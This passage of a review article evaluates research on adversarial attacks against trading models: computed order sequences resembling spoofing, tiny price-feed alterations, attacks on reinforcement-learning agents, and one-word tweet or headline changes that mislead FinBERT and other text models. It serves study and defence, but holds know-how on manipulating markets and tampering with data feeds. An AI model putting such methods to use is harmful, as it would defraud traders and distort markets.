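|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66 | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Multilayer | 36.56 | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40 | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41 | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Multilayer | 36.87 | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
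| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65 | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15 | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Multilayer | 35.69 | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11 | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The chosen orders did far more damage on Ford and General Electric than random orders with a budget of over $2 million, so the choice of orders matters more than the amount of money. The capital figures describe only the attacks that worked. Most attempts on the LSTM failed, and the successful ones may have been the easy cases, so its low figures don't mean that it was cheap to attack.

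The column for random orders doesn't show how many forecasts those orders changed. Even if they scrambled the forecasts completely, a model's accuracy would fall only to the level of guessing, which is less than four points lower in every case. Forecasts that change from right to wrong can also be offset by others that change from wrong to right. On Nvidia, random orders made the linear model 3.32 points more accurate. Only the LSTM on Nvidia and the multilayer network on General Electric beat guessing by more than that. Differences of two or three points in this experiment therefore deserve little weight.

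The attack on Nvidia was weak throughout. The Nvidia LSTM lost 1.55 points to chosen orders and 1.23 to random ones, a difference well within sampling error. The cause could be Nvidia's high share price or its low trading volume, which was about a fifth of Ford's in the data. The experiment can't separate the two because it includes no cheap stock with low volume and no expensive stock with high volume.

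Goldblum and colleagues conclude that neural networks recognise patterns better than linear models but are less robust. Their evidence on robustness is fairly good, at least for the multilayer network, which ended up below the linear model on all three stocks. Their evidence on accuracy is weaker. On General Electric, the LSTM was less accurate than the linear model, and the multilayer network's lead was only 0.46 points, about the size of the standard error.

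No trader could carry out this attack, because it requires future order books. In the formula above, the gradient for an order in the first second depends on order books from the final second. Goldblum and colleagues therefore propose the attack as a diagnostic for a model's owner, who has the parameters and the recordings. The owner could use it before deployment to look for small market changes that would make the model behave badly, or afterwards to investigate a major event.

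### Orders prepared in advance

For a more feasible attack, the researchers computed one fixed sequence of orders that should push many different forecasts towards a chosen answer. The sequence specifies how many shares to place, when, and how many price levels from the best price, so the attacker can use it whatever the share costs that day. It minimises

$$\sum_i L\big(f(\mathrm{SWA}(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\gamma\,T(\delta_i)$$

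where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a recorded minute of order books, *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the change that the orders make to it, and *y*<sub>target</sub> is the answer the attacker wants. The term *T* penalises orders that are large relative to the book, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The attack takes 50 recorded minutes at a time, computes five gradient steps for each, and adds 1.5 times their average to the planned orders. After 200 such rounds the plan is finished, and the attacker needs no further information about the market.

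The researchers prepared one sequence using the linear Ford model and another using the multilayer Ford network, then tested both on all three Ford models. They counted how often an initially correct forecast that differed from the attacker's target changed to that target.

| Model attacked | Orders prepared on the linear model | Orders prepared on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.90% |
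| Multilayer | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The attacker's shares made up around 1% of the book in every case, partly because of the size penalty. In one comparison, a sequence of orders made without the penalty equalled 3.8% of the book and fooled a model on 157 of 341 inputs, while one made with the penalty equalled 0.9% and fooled it on 123.

The 40.46% is the most striking result in the paper, because the attacker never used the LSTM's parameters or knew the future. But it is only seven points above the third of forecasts that would have matched the target if the orders had just made the LSTM pick at random among its three answers. If the LSTM's test set was about as large as the 341 inputs in the comparison above, the standard error is roughly 2.7 points, so the excess is probably real but small. The multilayer network's 36.10% is within about one standard error of a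 third.

An attacker gains more by pushing a model's forecasts in a chosen direction than by making them random. Someone with shares to sell, for example, wants the model to forecast "up" more often, which random forecasts wouldn't achieve. The published score can't be used to tell the two effects apart, because it leaves out forecasts that already matched the target and may have moved away from it. It also leaves out forecasts that were wrong before the attack. Only about a quarter of the LSTM's forecasts were both correct and different from the target, so the 40.46% amounts to about a tenth of all its forecasts, and the attacker can't tell in advance which ones those will be.

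A test with random orders of the same size would have helped, but the paper reports one only for the diagnostic attack. In that test, random orders reduced the Ford LSTM's lead over guessing by less than a third, so they evidently did not make its predictions random. This is some reason to think the computed sequence did more than add noise.

Nehemya and colleagues raise a different objection, that the order book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive. They conclude that the method is limited to stocks with low trading volume. The objection is weaker against a prepared sequence, which already has to work on order books the attacker has never seen. Their conclusion about volume also doesn't fit the results, since the attack did better on Ford than on Nvidia, which traded less, although price may explain that.

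Timing is a harder problem. In the experiment, the sequence of orders starts exactly when the model's 60-second window does, but a real attacker would not know when a rival's model makes its forecast. If the model makes a forecast every second, the orders are in the intended position within the window for only one forecast in sixty. A sequence might still work if it is a few seconds early or late, but that would need a separate test.

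### The resemblance to spoofing

Goldblum and colleagues observe that their algorithm found tricks that human spoofers already use. The orders it chooses for a single minute cluster far from the best prices, as a spoofer's often do. The prepared sequences alternate between buy and sell orders. One meant to produce the forecast "down", for example, consists of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders.

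The paper gives two explanations for this pattern. It may imitate downward momentum, or it may create a temporary low or high in the average, from which the model predicts a return to normal. The second explanation fits better with how the size-weighted average is calculated. Sell orders raise the average and buy orders lower it, so the sequence ends with a rise, and the model forecasts that the average will fall back.

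Human spoofing in a real market was similar in some respects. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, studied the Korea Exchange with data that identified each account. They found that some traders placed orders that were unlikely to execute but gave others the impression of a large imbalance. The spoofers made substantial extra profits, and about half of their spoofing orders accompanied day trading. They preferred volatile shares of smaller companies, and shares with low prices. The preference for low prices matches the difference between Ford and Nvidia, though nothing in the Korean results suggests that the spoofers had the same reason.

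The resemblance is weaker evidence that the algorithm discovered spoofing. A spoofer places orders far from the best price mainly so that nobody trades with them. The algorithm places orders there because the same number of shares moves a size-weighted average more, and it would probably do so even if its orders could never trade. It also never cancels an order and has no genuine order on the other side to profit from, so it found only one part of a spoofer's strategy, where to place the decoys.

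### The cost of orders that trade

An attack in the experiment cost less than a dollar on average, because few of the orders traded and prices rose about as often as they fell. A single attack can still gain or lose much more. The typical attack on the multilayer Ford network used about 2,700 shares. If they all traded and the price then moved one cent against the attacker, the attacker would lose $27, or $270 if it moved ten cents.

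The simulation probably overstates how often the decoys trade, because a real order would wait in the queue behind earlier ones. But real traders might notice the extra shares and sell into them or trade ahead of them, which a replay can't show.

Data from another market suggest how large the risk could be. CRA's *Layered Orders* (2022), a consultancy's analysis, found that 17% of trades in gold futures came at moments when trading went through at least two prices within the same millisecond. These moments occurred every 12 seconds on average, or about five times in the minute that one of these attacks lasts. A decoy at the best or second-best price could therefore trade in full before its owner had time to cancel it. Such moves are rarer in markets with more orders waiting, and an order ten price levels away is safer in any market.

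The experiment does not measure what the attacker would earn. To profit, the attacker needs the victim to trade on the changed forecast at a price that covers fees and any losses on the decoy orders. Goldblum and colleagues attack only the forecast and have no trading rule that would turn it into an order.

### One share at a time

Lee and colleagues report that spoofing in Korea became much rarer after the exchange changed what it disclosed about waiting orders. The format in which a model receives the order book can matter just as much. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021), by Wu, Mahfouz and two colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan, showed this with orders of the smallest permitted size. The experiment usefully complements the Nasdaq one because its models performed well above chance.

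Most order-book networks receive a list of only the best prices that have orders, and the number of shares at each. In an example from the paper, the mid price is $10.00 and nobody has an order at $9.95, $9.96, $10.03 or $10.06. An attacker places an order for one share at each of these prices. Every price beyond a filled gap moves down a place in the list, and the last ones drop off the end. These four added shares change the numbers in the list by a total of nearly 400. If the model receives the number of shares at every price within a fixed window, including the zeros, its inputs change by a total of four.

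Wu and colleagues tested this on ten days of data for five stocks on the Helsinki exchange. They trained the models on unaltered order books, then filled the gaps in the test data. DeepLOB is the strongest of the models that use the ordinary list. It combines an LSTM with the convolutional layers common in image classifiers. The alternative format in the table below is a running total of shares at successive prices within a window.

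| Model and input format | No added orders | Sell side | Buy side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB, list | 77.30% | 69.02% | 63.94% | 51.35% |
| LSTM, list | 70.74% | 65.85% | 63.33% | 57.79% |
| LSTM, running totals | 77.46% | 77.46% | 77.47% | 77.47% |

Even a network that is right three-quarters of the time can evidently be fragile, so the results of Goldblum and colleagues aren't just a product of weak models. The labels here are also cleaner, because the added orders are behind the best prices and don't change the mid price. Cancelling them therefore can't make a forecast come true, as it can when the labels are based on a size-weighted average.

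However, the attacker fills every gap in the same way each time, without computing the orders against a model. This disrupts the forecasts but doesn't steer them. Changing the format removes this particular weakness, but the experiment did not test the new formats with a gradient attack, and they might fail against one. The accuracy also depends heavily on the data. In its own tests, *StochLOB* (2026) reports accuracy of only 51–63% for DeepLOB, in one case below a simple logistic regression.

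*StochLOB* tries to make order-book models more robust by training them on data with occasional very large random shocks, like those of a turbulent market. The paper acknowledges that these shocks spread evenly in all directions, while real disturbances are concentrated in a few. An attacker would choose a single direction, so this training does not guarantee protection against an attack.

### Attackers with a profit and loss account

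A simulated market can measure who gains and who loses, which a replay cannot. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulates a small market with 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. About half of the investors only buy and the rest only sell. The market maker adds up the shares wanted and offered, then raises its prices if demand exceeds supply and lowers them otherwise. This rule is fixed and uses no neural network.

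The attacker doesn't know the rule, so it trains its own model to predict the next market movement. The model is a logistic regression on the prices and sizes at 20 levels on each side of the book, and about 70% of its predictions are right. For each state of the book, a one-step gradient attack gives the direction in which every price and size should change. The attacker uses only the directions for sizes. Where a buy size should increase, it adds a one-lot buy order. Where a buy size should decrease, it can't withdraw other people's orders, so it places a sell order at the same depth. In the next round, it cancels all its orders and starts again.

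Miot ran 5,000 simulations of 200 rounds for each of three markets: one without an attacker, one with a trader who places the same kind of orders at random, and one with the attacker. The market maker's average profit fell to 71% of its usual level with the random trader and 67% with the attacker. Its median profit fell to 95% with the random trader and 92% with the attacker. Most of the harm came from having another trader who places small orders everywhere, and using the gradient to choose those orders lowered profit by another three or four percentage points. The gap between chosen and random changes was much larger on the logistic regression itself, so the attacker lost much of its advantage when it had to turn the changes into orders.

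The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, compared with the market maker's usual average profit of 177,000. The investors' average loss halved, from 4,000 to 2,000. Miot acknowledges that making the attacker profitable would take more work. The experiment is also a weak test of the method because the victim reacts only to the total imbalance. An ordinary spoofer could fool such a market maker with one large order, which might do more damage than 40 carefully placed small ones.

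*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) has more realistic victims. Two are research systems: a baseline trained by reinforcement learning and an ensemble of several models. The third is automated trading software from an unnamed industrial partner, which makes this a rare published attack on a company's own product. The attacker is another neural network that trades in the same simulated market and has no other access to the victim. The researchers argue that attacks which need the victim's gradients don't suit this setting, because the exchanges' secure interfaces shield the models.

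On average over three configurations of the simulated market, the attack reduced the potential profits of the baseline by 139.4%, the ensemble by 93.7% and the partner company's software by 85.5%. The baseline's reduction exceeds 100% because its potential gain became a loss.

The attacker also used a significantly smaller budget than its victims. That makes the attack cheaper to attempt but doesn't make it profitable. An attacker that only harms a rival would need another way to earn money, such as a position elsewhere that gains when the victim loses.

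Simulated markets can also have weaknesses of their own that an attacker may exploit by accident. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) demonstrates one in LOBGAN, a neural network that generates realistic orders in response to the state of the book. LOBGAN sets the price of each new order relative to the current best price, so an attacker who keeps a single sell order slightly below the others drags down the prices of all the sell orders that follow. The researchers describe this as a flaw in the simulator that doesn't represent a real market. A trading network that learned to attack inside LOBGAN could find the same trick and appear skilled at manipulating prices.

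## What happens when the prices a model receives are altered?

An attacker on the data feed can alter the prices a model receives without placing orders, and very small changes are enough to steer its forecast. In their main experiment, Nehemya and colleagues changed prices by about 0.02%, and three different networks then forecast a rise in more than 92% of cases, including most of those in which the price was about to fall. The financial damage is less certain, because Nehemya and colleagues did not connect their networks to a trading account, and the experiments that did so found losses that were small or hard to tell from chance.

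The same method serves an intruder on one victim's connection, a dishonest broker, or someone who has taken over an honest broker's systems.

### Preparing the change in advance

Nehemya and colleagues used one-minute price records for large US companies from September 2017 to mid-February 2018. They trained three networks to forecast, from a 25-minute window of prices, whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. One network consists of ordinary layers, one adds a convolutional layer and one uses two LSTM layers. They trained the networks on data up to 1 January 2018, prepared the attack on data from the next three days and tested it on the following six weeks. For each week, they drew 100 windows that preceded a rise and 100 that preceded a fall.

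The attacker wants a single perturbation *δ* that makes the network forecast "up" for as many windows as possible, while the overall length of *δ* stays within a limit *ε*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with *δ* = 0 and 120 recorded windows, with rises and falls equally represented. Split the windows into batches.
2. Add *δ* to every window in a batch and count how many the network now classifies as "up". If the proportion reaches a threshold set by the attacker, move on to the next batch.
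3. If it doesn't, use repeated small gradient steps to find the smallest extra change *r* that brings the batch up to the threshold.
4. Add *r* to *δ*. If the result is longer than *ε*, shrink it to *ε*.
5. After the last batch, test *δ* on all 120 windows. Stop if it reaches the threshold, and otherwise go through the batches again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If the rounds run out, the attacker has to accept a lower success rate or a larger change. The windows that preceded rises are included so that *δ* doesn't spoil forecasts that already suit the attacker. Once *δ* is finished, applying it takes only addition, which is fast enough for a live feed.

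### Why two cents can be enough

Preprocessing summarizes the raw prices before the networks receive them. It divides the 25 minutes into five groups of five and calculates each group's average price, the spread of its prices, and its trend, which is the slope of the straight line that best fits the five closing prices. The networks' 17 inputs are the spreads, the trends, the percentage changes between successive averages, and the time of day.

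A trend over five minutes is easy to distort. A hypothetical $100 share with an annual volatility of 20% typically moves about six cents in a minute. If the attacker lowers the first two closing prices in a five-minute group by two cents and raises the last two by two cents, this adds 1.2 cents a minute to the slope. If the price follows a random walk, the slope normally varies by a little over three cents a minute, so the attack shifts this input by more than a third of its usual variation without moving any price by more than 0.02%. The attacker can do the same in all five groups at once.

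Timing is a problem here, as it is for orders prepared in advance. One minute later, the groups start one price further along, and the same alterations add only 0.2 cents a minute to the slope. After two minutes, they subtract 0.8 cents a minute, which pushes the forecast towards "down". The experiment avoids this problem because it adds *δ* separately to each window it tests, whereas a real attacker sends each price only once.

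### What random noise does

The researchers compared their attack with random changes of the same size. In the first test, on Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple, this noise changed the proportion of "up" forecasts by no more than about 2%. They concluded that noise does not affect the networks' predictions, but a second experiment, on 15 shares in three price groups, suggests otherwise.

| Price group | Average price | Average change | "Up" forecasts under attack | Forecasts changed by attack | Forecasts changed by noise |
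|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.35% | 41.41% | 15.64% |
| Medium | $545 | $0.152 | 89.55% | 39.58% | 15.96% |
| Low | $141 | $0.036 | 93.93% | 43.93% | 18.08% |

Nehemya and colleagues define the figures in the last two columns as the percentage of inputs misclassified. They must instead be the percentage of forecasts that changed, because the networks misclassify a third of unaltered inputs, and random noise would not halve that error rate. If so, noise changes about one forecast in six. It changes roughly as many from "up" to "down" as from "down" to "up", so the total number of each stays almost the same. A trader would still care, because a data error of a few cents could reverse the next trade.

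The attack changes about two and a half times as many forecasts as noise does, and it changes them in one direction. In every price group, the percentage of "up" forecasts is almost exactly 50 points higher than the percentage of changed forecasts, as would happen if half the forecasts had been "up" without the attack and every change went from "down" to "up". The 92% is still a very strong result, but it should be compared with the 50% that an attack with no effect would score.

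The researchers suggest that cheaper shares are the safer target and recommend testing some below $100. Very cheap shares might be harder to attack, however. On a $10 share, 0.02% is a fifth of a cent, but US exchanges at the time quoted such shares in whole cents. The attacker would have to change the price by a larger percentage or send prices that could not occur.

The attack performed worst in the week of 2–8 February 2018. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the falling market, since it is hard to make a network forecast a rise when the preceding 25 minutes contain a crash. Larger price movements could also explain the result, because they would make a fixed change of 0.02% matter less. The researchers tested only attacks aimed at "up". An attack aimed at "down" would help to separate the two explanations, since it should have done unusually well that week if the market's direction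 was the cause, but badly if volatility was.

### Forecasts that are right two times in three

Before the attack, the networks correctly predicted the direction of large companies' share prices over five minutes about 66% to 68% of the time on new data. This is very high for such a task. A trader with that accuracy and low enough costs could repeat the bet dozens of times a day on hundreds of shares.

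Part of the accuracy may come from how the researchers measured the outcome. They describe it as the price movement at the end of the next five minutes, but do not specify the starting price. Suppose the last five closing prices are $100.00 four times and then $100.10, averaging $100.02. If the price never moves again, the next five-minute average will be $100.10, which is a rise if measured from the previous average. A network could easily forecast this rise, but nobody could profit from it, because a buyer would already have to pay $100.10.

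The effect is large even when prices follow a pure random walk, which nobody can predict. Suppose a rule forecasts "up" whenever the latest price is above the average of the last five. It is right about 70% of the time if the outcome compares one five-minute average with the next, and about 64% of the time if the outcome compares the last average with the price five minutes later. The networks' results fall between the two. If the outcome is instead measured from the latest price, the effect disappears and the networks' results are remarkably good.

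A network that mostly measures how far the latest price is from its recent average would be easy to fool by changing prices at the end of the window by a few cents. Its owner would lose little, since its forecasts were never worth much. Nehemya and colleagues assume that any accuracy above 50% can support a profitable strategy, but this ignores trading costs and holds only if a trader could have captured the predicted price change. Repeating the experiment on a system with a record of profits after costs would show whether the attack also works on a network with valuable forecasts.

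### Three networks with the same inputs

The researchers also tried transfer attacks, computing *δ* on each network and using it on the other two. These attacks were almost as effective as those on the original network. Between 94.3% and 95.0% of forecasts were "up" for IBM shares, and between 93.2% and 94.6% for Apple shares.

The networks differ only in their layers, though, and share the same training data, 17 inputs and forecasting horizon. Nehemya and colleagues think the shared preprocessing probably explains why the attack transfers so well. If *δ* works mainly by tilting the five trends, it should work on any network that gives weight to those trends, whatever its layers. The result is therefore good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know a network's design, but it doesn't show that the attacker can succeed without knowing its inputs. The attack might not affect a rival's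 system that used the order book, or hourly averages instead of five-minute ones.

That limitation matters less for amateur traders. Firms keep their systems secret and few open-source ones exist, so inexperienced traders may all copy the same code. An attacker could then download the victims' preprocessing, train a network on public prices and be in much the same position as the researchers. The experiment is weak evidence about firms that use their own inputs.

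### One altered price in two years

A wrong forecast matters only through the trades that follow it, and *The Ephemeral Threat*, a 2025 paper by Rizvani and colleagues, examines its effect on those trades. The targeted system uses an LSTM to forecast the next day's price for each of 38 shares and fixed rules to decide what to buy and sell. Without interference, it gained 25% in a two-year simulation.

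This attacker is much weaker than the one Nehemya and colleagues imagined. Apruzzese and Rizvani explain in a summary of the project that the attacker can intercept the data from the broker but has no access to the system. A conspicuous change might lead the owner to switch brokers, so the attacker makes one small change, on one day, that looks like a transmission error. Without the model's parameters, the attacker can't work out which day or what size of change would do the most damage. The researchers tried changes on each of the simulation's 666 days, and over 60% of them lowered the final return.

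A rate of 60% is not obviously high. One changed trade affects all the later ones, so if the system's choices were no better than luck, and the original run had ordinary luck, about half of all changes that had any effect would lower the final return. The rate could exceed one half for at least two reasons unrelated to an attacker. First, a system with real skill usually makes better choices than random ones, so a random alteration is more likely to hurt than help. Second, the original run may have been lucky. Suppose that slightly different versions of the system would have gained between 15% and 30%, with 60% of them gaining less than 25%. Any disturbance that reshuffled the later trades would then lower the return about 60% of the time.

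The original run may have been lucky, because the researchers needed a profitable system to attack, and choosing a system for its good result over a period tends to select for luck in that period. The number of trials doesn't remove this problem, because all 666 share one market history and one original run. A result of 60% would be about five standard errors above one half only if the trials were independent.

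A useful control would be to cancel or reverse one trade at random, many times over, and count how often the return fell. Another would be to repeat the experiment over several periods, including some in which the system lost money. The average change in return would be more informative than the percentage of trials in which the return fell. If the return fell by 0.1 percentage points in six trials out of ten and rose by 0.5 in the other four, the attack would have raised it by 0.14 points on average.

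The attacker in this experiment cannot optimise anything, so the altered price is closer to what research on image classifiers calls noise than to an adversarial perturbation. The experiment is still useful as a test of data quality, because an accidental error in a price could have the same effect. In later work on news headlines, Rizvani and colleagues defend the choice of a weak attacker by arguing that trading systems are highly secure, so the full access that most earlier attacks assume is hard to obtain.

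### Agents that choose their own trades

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses its trades directly, without a separate forecast, so the attacker tries to change that choice. Faghan attacked two agents built on deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each possible action and take the one with the highest estimate.

The basic agent trades one share at a time using one-minute Russian stock prices. It receives the last ten minutes of data and can buy, wait or sell. The other agent comes from TensorTrade, an open-source framework that, according to Faghan, people use for real trading in shares and cryptocurrencies. It starts with $10,000 and ten bitcoins, receives hourly data and chooses among 181 actions, which combine buying or selling with various trade sizes and exit points. The attacker knows the parameters of both agents.

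| Agent | Attack | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One-step gradient | 31,779 | 21,001 (66%) |
| Basic | Carlini–Wagner | 31,779 | 13,063 (41%) |
| TensorTrade | One-step gradient | 242 | 6 (2%) |
| TensorTrade | Carlini–Wagner | 246 | 6 (2%) |

The one-step attack moves every input a fixed distance in the harmful direction, and Faghan repeated it with larger distances if it failed. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. Both did badly against the more realistic agent. The comparison with the basic agent is a little unfair, because on TensorTrade an attack had to change the type of action, such as turning a purchase into a sale, not just the size of the trade. Faghan also describes the Carlini–Wagner attack used there as a weaker version of the one used on the basic agent. Even so, an attacker with full knowledge of the network failed about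 98% of the time.

Some of the successes would also have been easy to notice. In one, the attack changed a price fall of 0.02% in an hour to a fall of 3%, and the agent switched from selling to buying. The attack moved another of the agent's inputs, an index of recent gains and losses, only from 58.7 to 58.4. A real fall of 3% would have moved the index much further, since the system calculates both numbers from the same prices. An attacker on the data feed could hardly have produced that combination. They would have needed access to the system after preprocessing, where simpler sabotage is possible. Nehemya and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the prices and then calculating the inputs from them.

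The untargeted attacks changed the TensorTrade agent's net worth by no more than a few hundred dollars over 250 hours, on a portfolio worth well over $50,000, and at times the attacked agent was ahead of the unattacked one. Attacks that pushed the agent toward the action it valued least did more harm, about $2,000. Faghan also tried a much cruder attack that delivered each observation one step late. This requires no gradients or knowledge of the network, and a filter for abnormal prices would not catch it because every number the agent receives is genuine.

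### Attacks on uncertainty and on trend

A trader may want to know how uncertain a forecast is as well as its direction, so some networks forecast a range of outcomes. For each future day, they give an average *μ* and a spread *σ*, draw a random price from that distribution, and use it as an input for the next day. Thousands of these simulated paths give the chance that a price will pass a certain level, which is needed to value many options. An attack on such a network is harder to compute because random draws come between the input and the result.

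Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, solved this by drawing the random numbers first. Each simulated price is then

$$y_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\,\eta_i$$

where *η<sub>i</sub>* is a random number from a standard bell curve that stays fixed while the attacker varies the input. If *μ* is $101, *σ* is $2 and *η* is 0.5, the simulated price is $102. If a small change to the input raises *μ* by 10 cents and *σ* by 2 cents, it becomes $102.11. With *η* fixed, the path is an ordinary function of the input, so the software can compute its gradient, and the attacker averages the gradients over many paths. The alternative is to weight whole paths by how much more likely the altered input makes them, which gives much noisier estimates. The fixed-number method produced the better attacks on both stock trading and electricity demand.

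The method lets an attacker target almost any property of the forecast. For example, they could reduce the spread without changing the average, so that a system that sizes its trades by risk takes positions that are too large. A test that checks only whether the forecast gets the direction right would miss this. The attack requires the network's parameters and computes a separate perturbation for each input, so it faces the same practical objections as the other white-box attacks.

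The trend of a forecast can be a target too. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, an undergraduate research project, reports attacks on N-HiTS, a modern forecasting network, trained on ten years of daily prices for several hundred large US companies. It uses the last 100 days to forecast the next 20. Earlier work had used simpler targets. Gallagher and colleagues, for instance, ran the one-step gradient attack on a three-layer convolutional network that forecast Google's share price. Luszczynski argues that merely increasing a forecast's error gives an attacker no clear advantage, and instead minimises

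$$L=c\,e^{-d\,m}$$

where *m* is the slope of the forecast and *c* and *d* are positive constants. The loss falls as the slope rises, and it penalises a downward slope heavily. One version measures the slope between the first and last forecast prices, and another uses the line of best fit. The attacker can change each day's price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

| Attack | Average error ($) | Slope between endpoints ($ a day) | Slope of best-fit line ($ a day) |
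|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| Maximise the error | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| Raise the endpoint slope | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| Raise the best-fit slope | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |

The attack that maximised forecasting error barely affected the trend, while the endpoint attack doubled the trend's slope but increased the error by only 5%. Ranking the attacks by error would therefore put the one most useful to an attacker last. This is the best argument so far for measuring attacks on trading models by how well they achieve the attacker's goal.

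The attack is less realistic. Its 2% limit is a hundred times the change that Nehemya and colleagues used. Prices move more in a day than in a minute, but 2% still exceeds the typical daily movement of about 1.3% for a share with 20% annual volatility. A classifier trained to recognise altered prices did little better than guessing, but daily closing prices are public, so the change could be detected by checking them on another website. With a limit of 0.5%, the endpoint slope rose by about 30%.

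The timing is a bigger objection. The attack adjusts 300 days of prices together, so the change to an early price can depend on prices from months later, which an attacker working in real time would not have. The slopes describe a 200-day curve assembled from many overlapping 20-day forecasts, and no trader would base a decision on that curve because most of it is already in the past by the time it is complete.

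### What control of the feed is worth

Breaking into a private investor's data feed may be easier than it sounds. Faghan cites a security review in which 64% of trading applications sent login or trading data without encryption. Professional firms' connections are presumably better protected. Someone who has broken into a feed, or who runs it, could commit several kinds of fraud, and fooling a neural network is one of the more complicated.

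A system that makes a false forecast from altered data still trades at the real market price. Suppose the forecast leads it to buy 1,000 shares at $141 on a public exchange. If the gap between the bid and the ask is two cents, the victim pays about one cent a share more than the mid price, or $10 in total, plus fees. That $10 could go to any seller. The victim also loses whatever its forecasts would have earned with unaltered data, but the attacker doesn't receive that money.

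A dishonest broker that fills clients' orders itself can cheat them more directly by displaying a false price. If the real bid is $141.00 and the broker displays $140.96, a client who sells 1,000 shares at the displayed price receives $40 too little. The change is about as small as the ones in the experiment by Nehemya and colleagues, and it works whether a neural network, a fixed rule or a person decided to sell. The broker doesn't need gradients, a substitute model or knowledge of when the client makes its forecasts.

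An intruder who can read unencrypted logins could take over the account and trade from it. Nehemya and colleagues mention such thefts among crimes that already happen. In *On the Feasibility of Automating Stock Market Manipulation*, Yagemann, Chung and colleagues (2020) estimate what larger-scale manipulation could earn with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They calculate that 1,000 machines gathered over a year could turn $100,000 into $1,022,000, with each attack lasting less than a minute. Nobody has carried out this scheme, but no experiment with adversarial perturbations of a price feed includes even an estimate of the attacker's profit.

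Small perturbations would appeal to an attacker mainly because they are hard to prove. A stolen account leaves a record of unauthorised trades, and a client may notice orders filled at the wrong price. A price that is wrong by 0.02% could pass for an ordinary data error, and the victim's own system makes the bad trade. This would suit an attacker who wanted to harm a rival over months and didn't need to take the other side of the trades. It would also suit a broker with many clients, who could buy a share, push the clients' systems towards predicting a rise, and sell to them as they bought. That scheme is profitable only if the clients trade enough to raise the real price by more than the broker's costs, and none of these experiments includes a market in which clients' trades could do that.

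## Can a trading system be misled through the news it reads?

Researchers have misled trading systems with altered headlines, invented reports and a single changed word in a tweet. In the largest experiment, false news changed 62% of a language model's trading decisions. The effect on returns is less clear, because some simulated systems lost several percentage points while others ended up with more money.

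### One changed word

Before trading systems used large language models, some researchers built smaller networks that combined recent prices with tweets. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three that forecast whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks and about 57,500 tweets from 2014 to 2016, and excluded days when a share's price hardly moved.

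An attacker who can't edit somebody else's tweet can still quote it and post a near copy with one word changed, and the network then reads both versions. An algorithm chooses which tweet to copy, which word to change and which near-synonym to use. These are yes-or-no choices, so the usual small gradient steps don't apply. The researchers let each choice take fractional values during the search, such as 0.7 of one synonym and 0.3 of another, and picked the highest-scoring options at the end. They also tried a search that settled the choices one after another. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts that each method changed.

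| Network | Random change | All choices together | Choices in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

On Stocknet and FinGRU, the chosen words worked about three times as often as random ones. FinLSTM was so fragile that random changes worked more than half as well as chosen ones. Changing more words or more tweets made the attack only slightly more effective.

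In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, one of the researchers says that an attacker doesn't need access to an investor's model. The experiment didn't test this, because both searches used the network under attack to pick the words. A reader might also notice the change, since in the paper's example a company's details are "expected to be exercised in on Tuesday" instead of "filled in".

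The researchers also simulated an investor who bought stocks that Stocknet predicted would rise and sold them a day later. Over two years, $10,000 shrank to about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. The extra loss is large, but few people would keep using a system that lost a quarter of their money even without an attack. IBM Research reports that the networks were academic ones, similar to those in use but probably not used directly by traders.

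The success rates also cover only forecasts that were correct before the attack, whereas a real attacker would turn some wrong forecasts into right ones. Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy for this kind of forecasting at about 60%. If a network with that accuracy had 16.8% of all its forecasts reversed, right and wrong alike, its accuracy would fall by 0.168 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 3.4 percentage points. Reversing 16.8% of only the correct forecasts would lower it by 10.1 points.

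Newer attacks are much more successful against the language models that score financial text as positive or negative. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues) reports that attacks using fluent text had success rates of up to 93.4% against one of these models, FinBERT.

### Headlines that look unchanged

In their 2026 experiment, Rizvani and colleagues put FinBERT inside a complete trading system to find out what its errors would cost. The system trades ten large US stocks, at most once a day each. An LSTM forecasts the next day's price from the last 50 days of prices and volumes. A language model matches each headline to a company, and FinBERT gives the headline a score from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). The system then combines the two signals for each stock:

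$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s}$$

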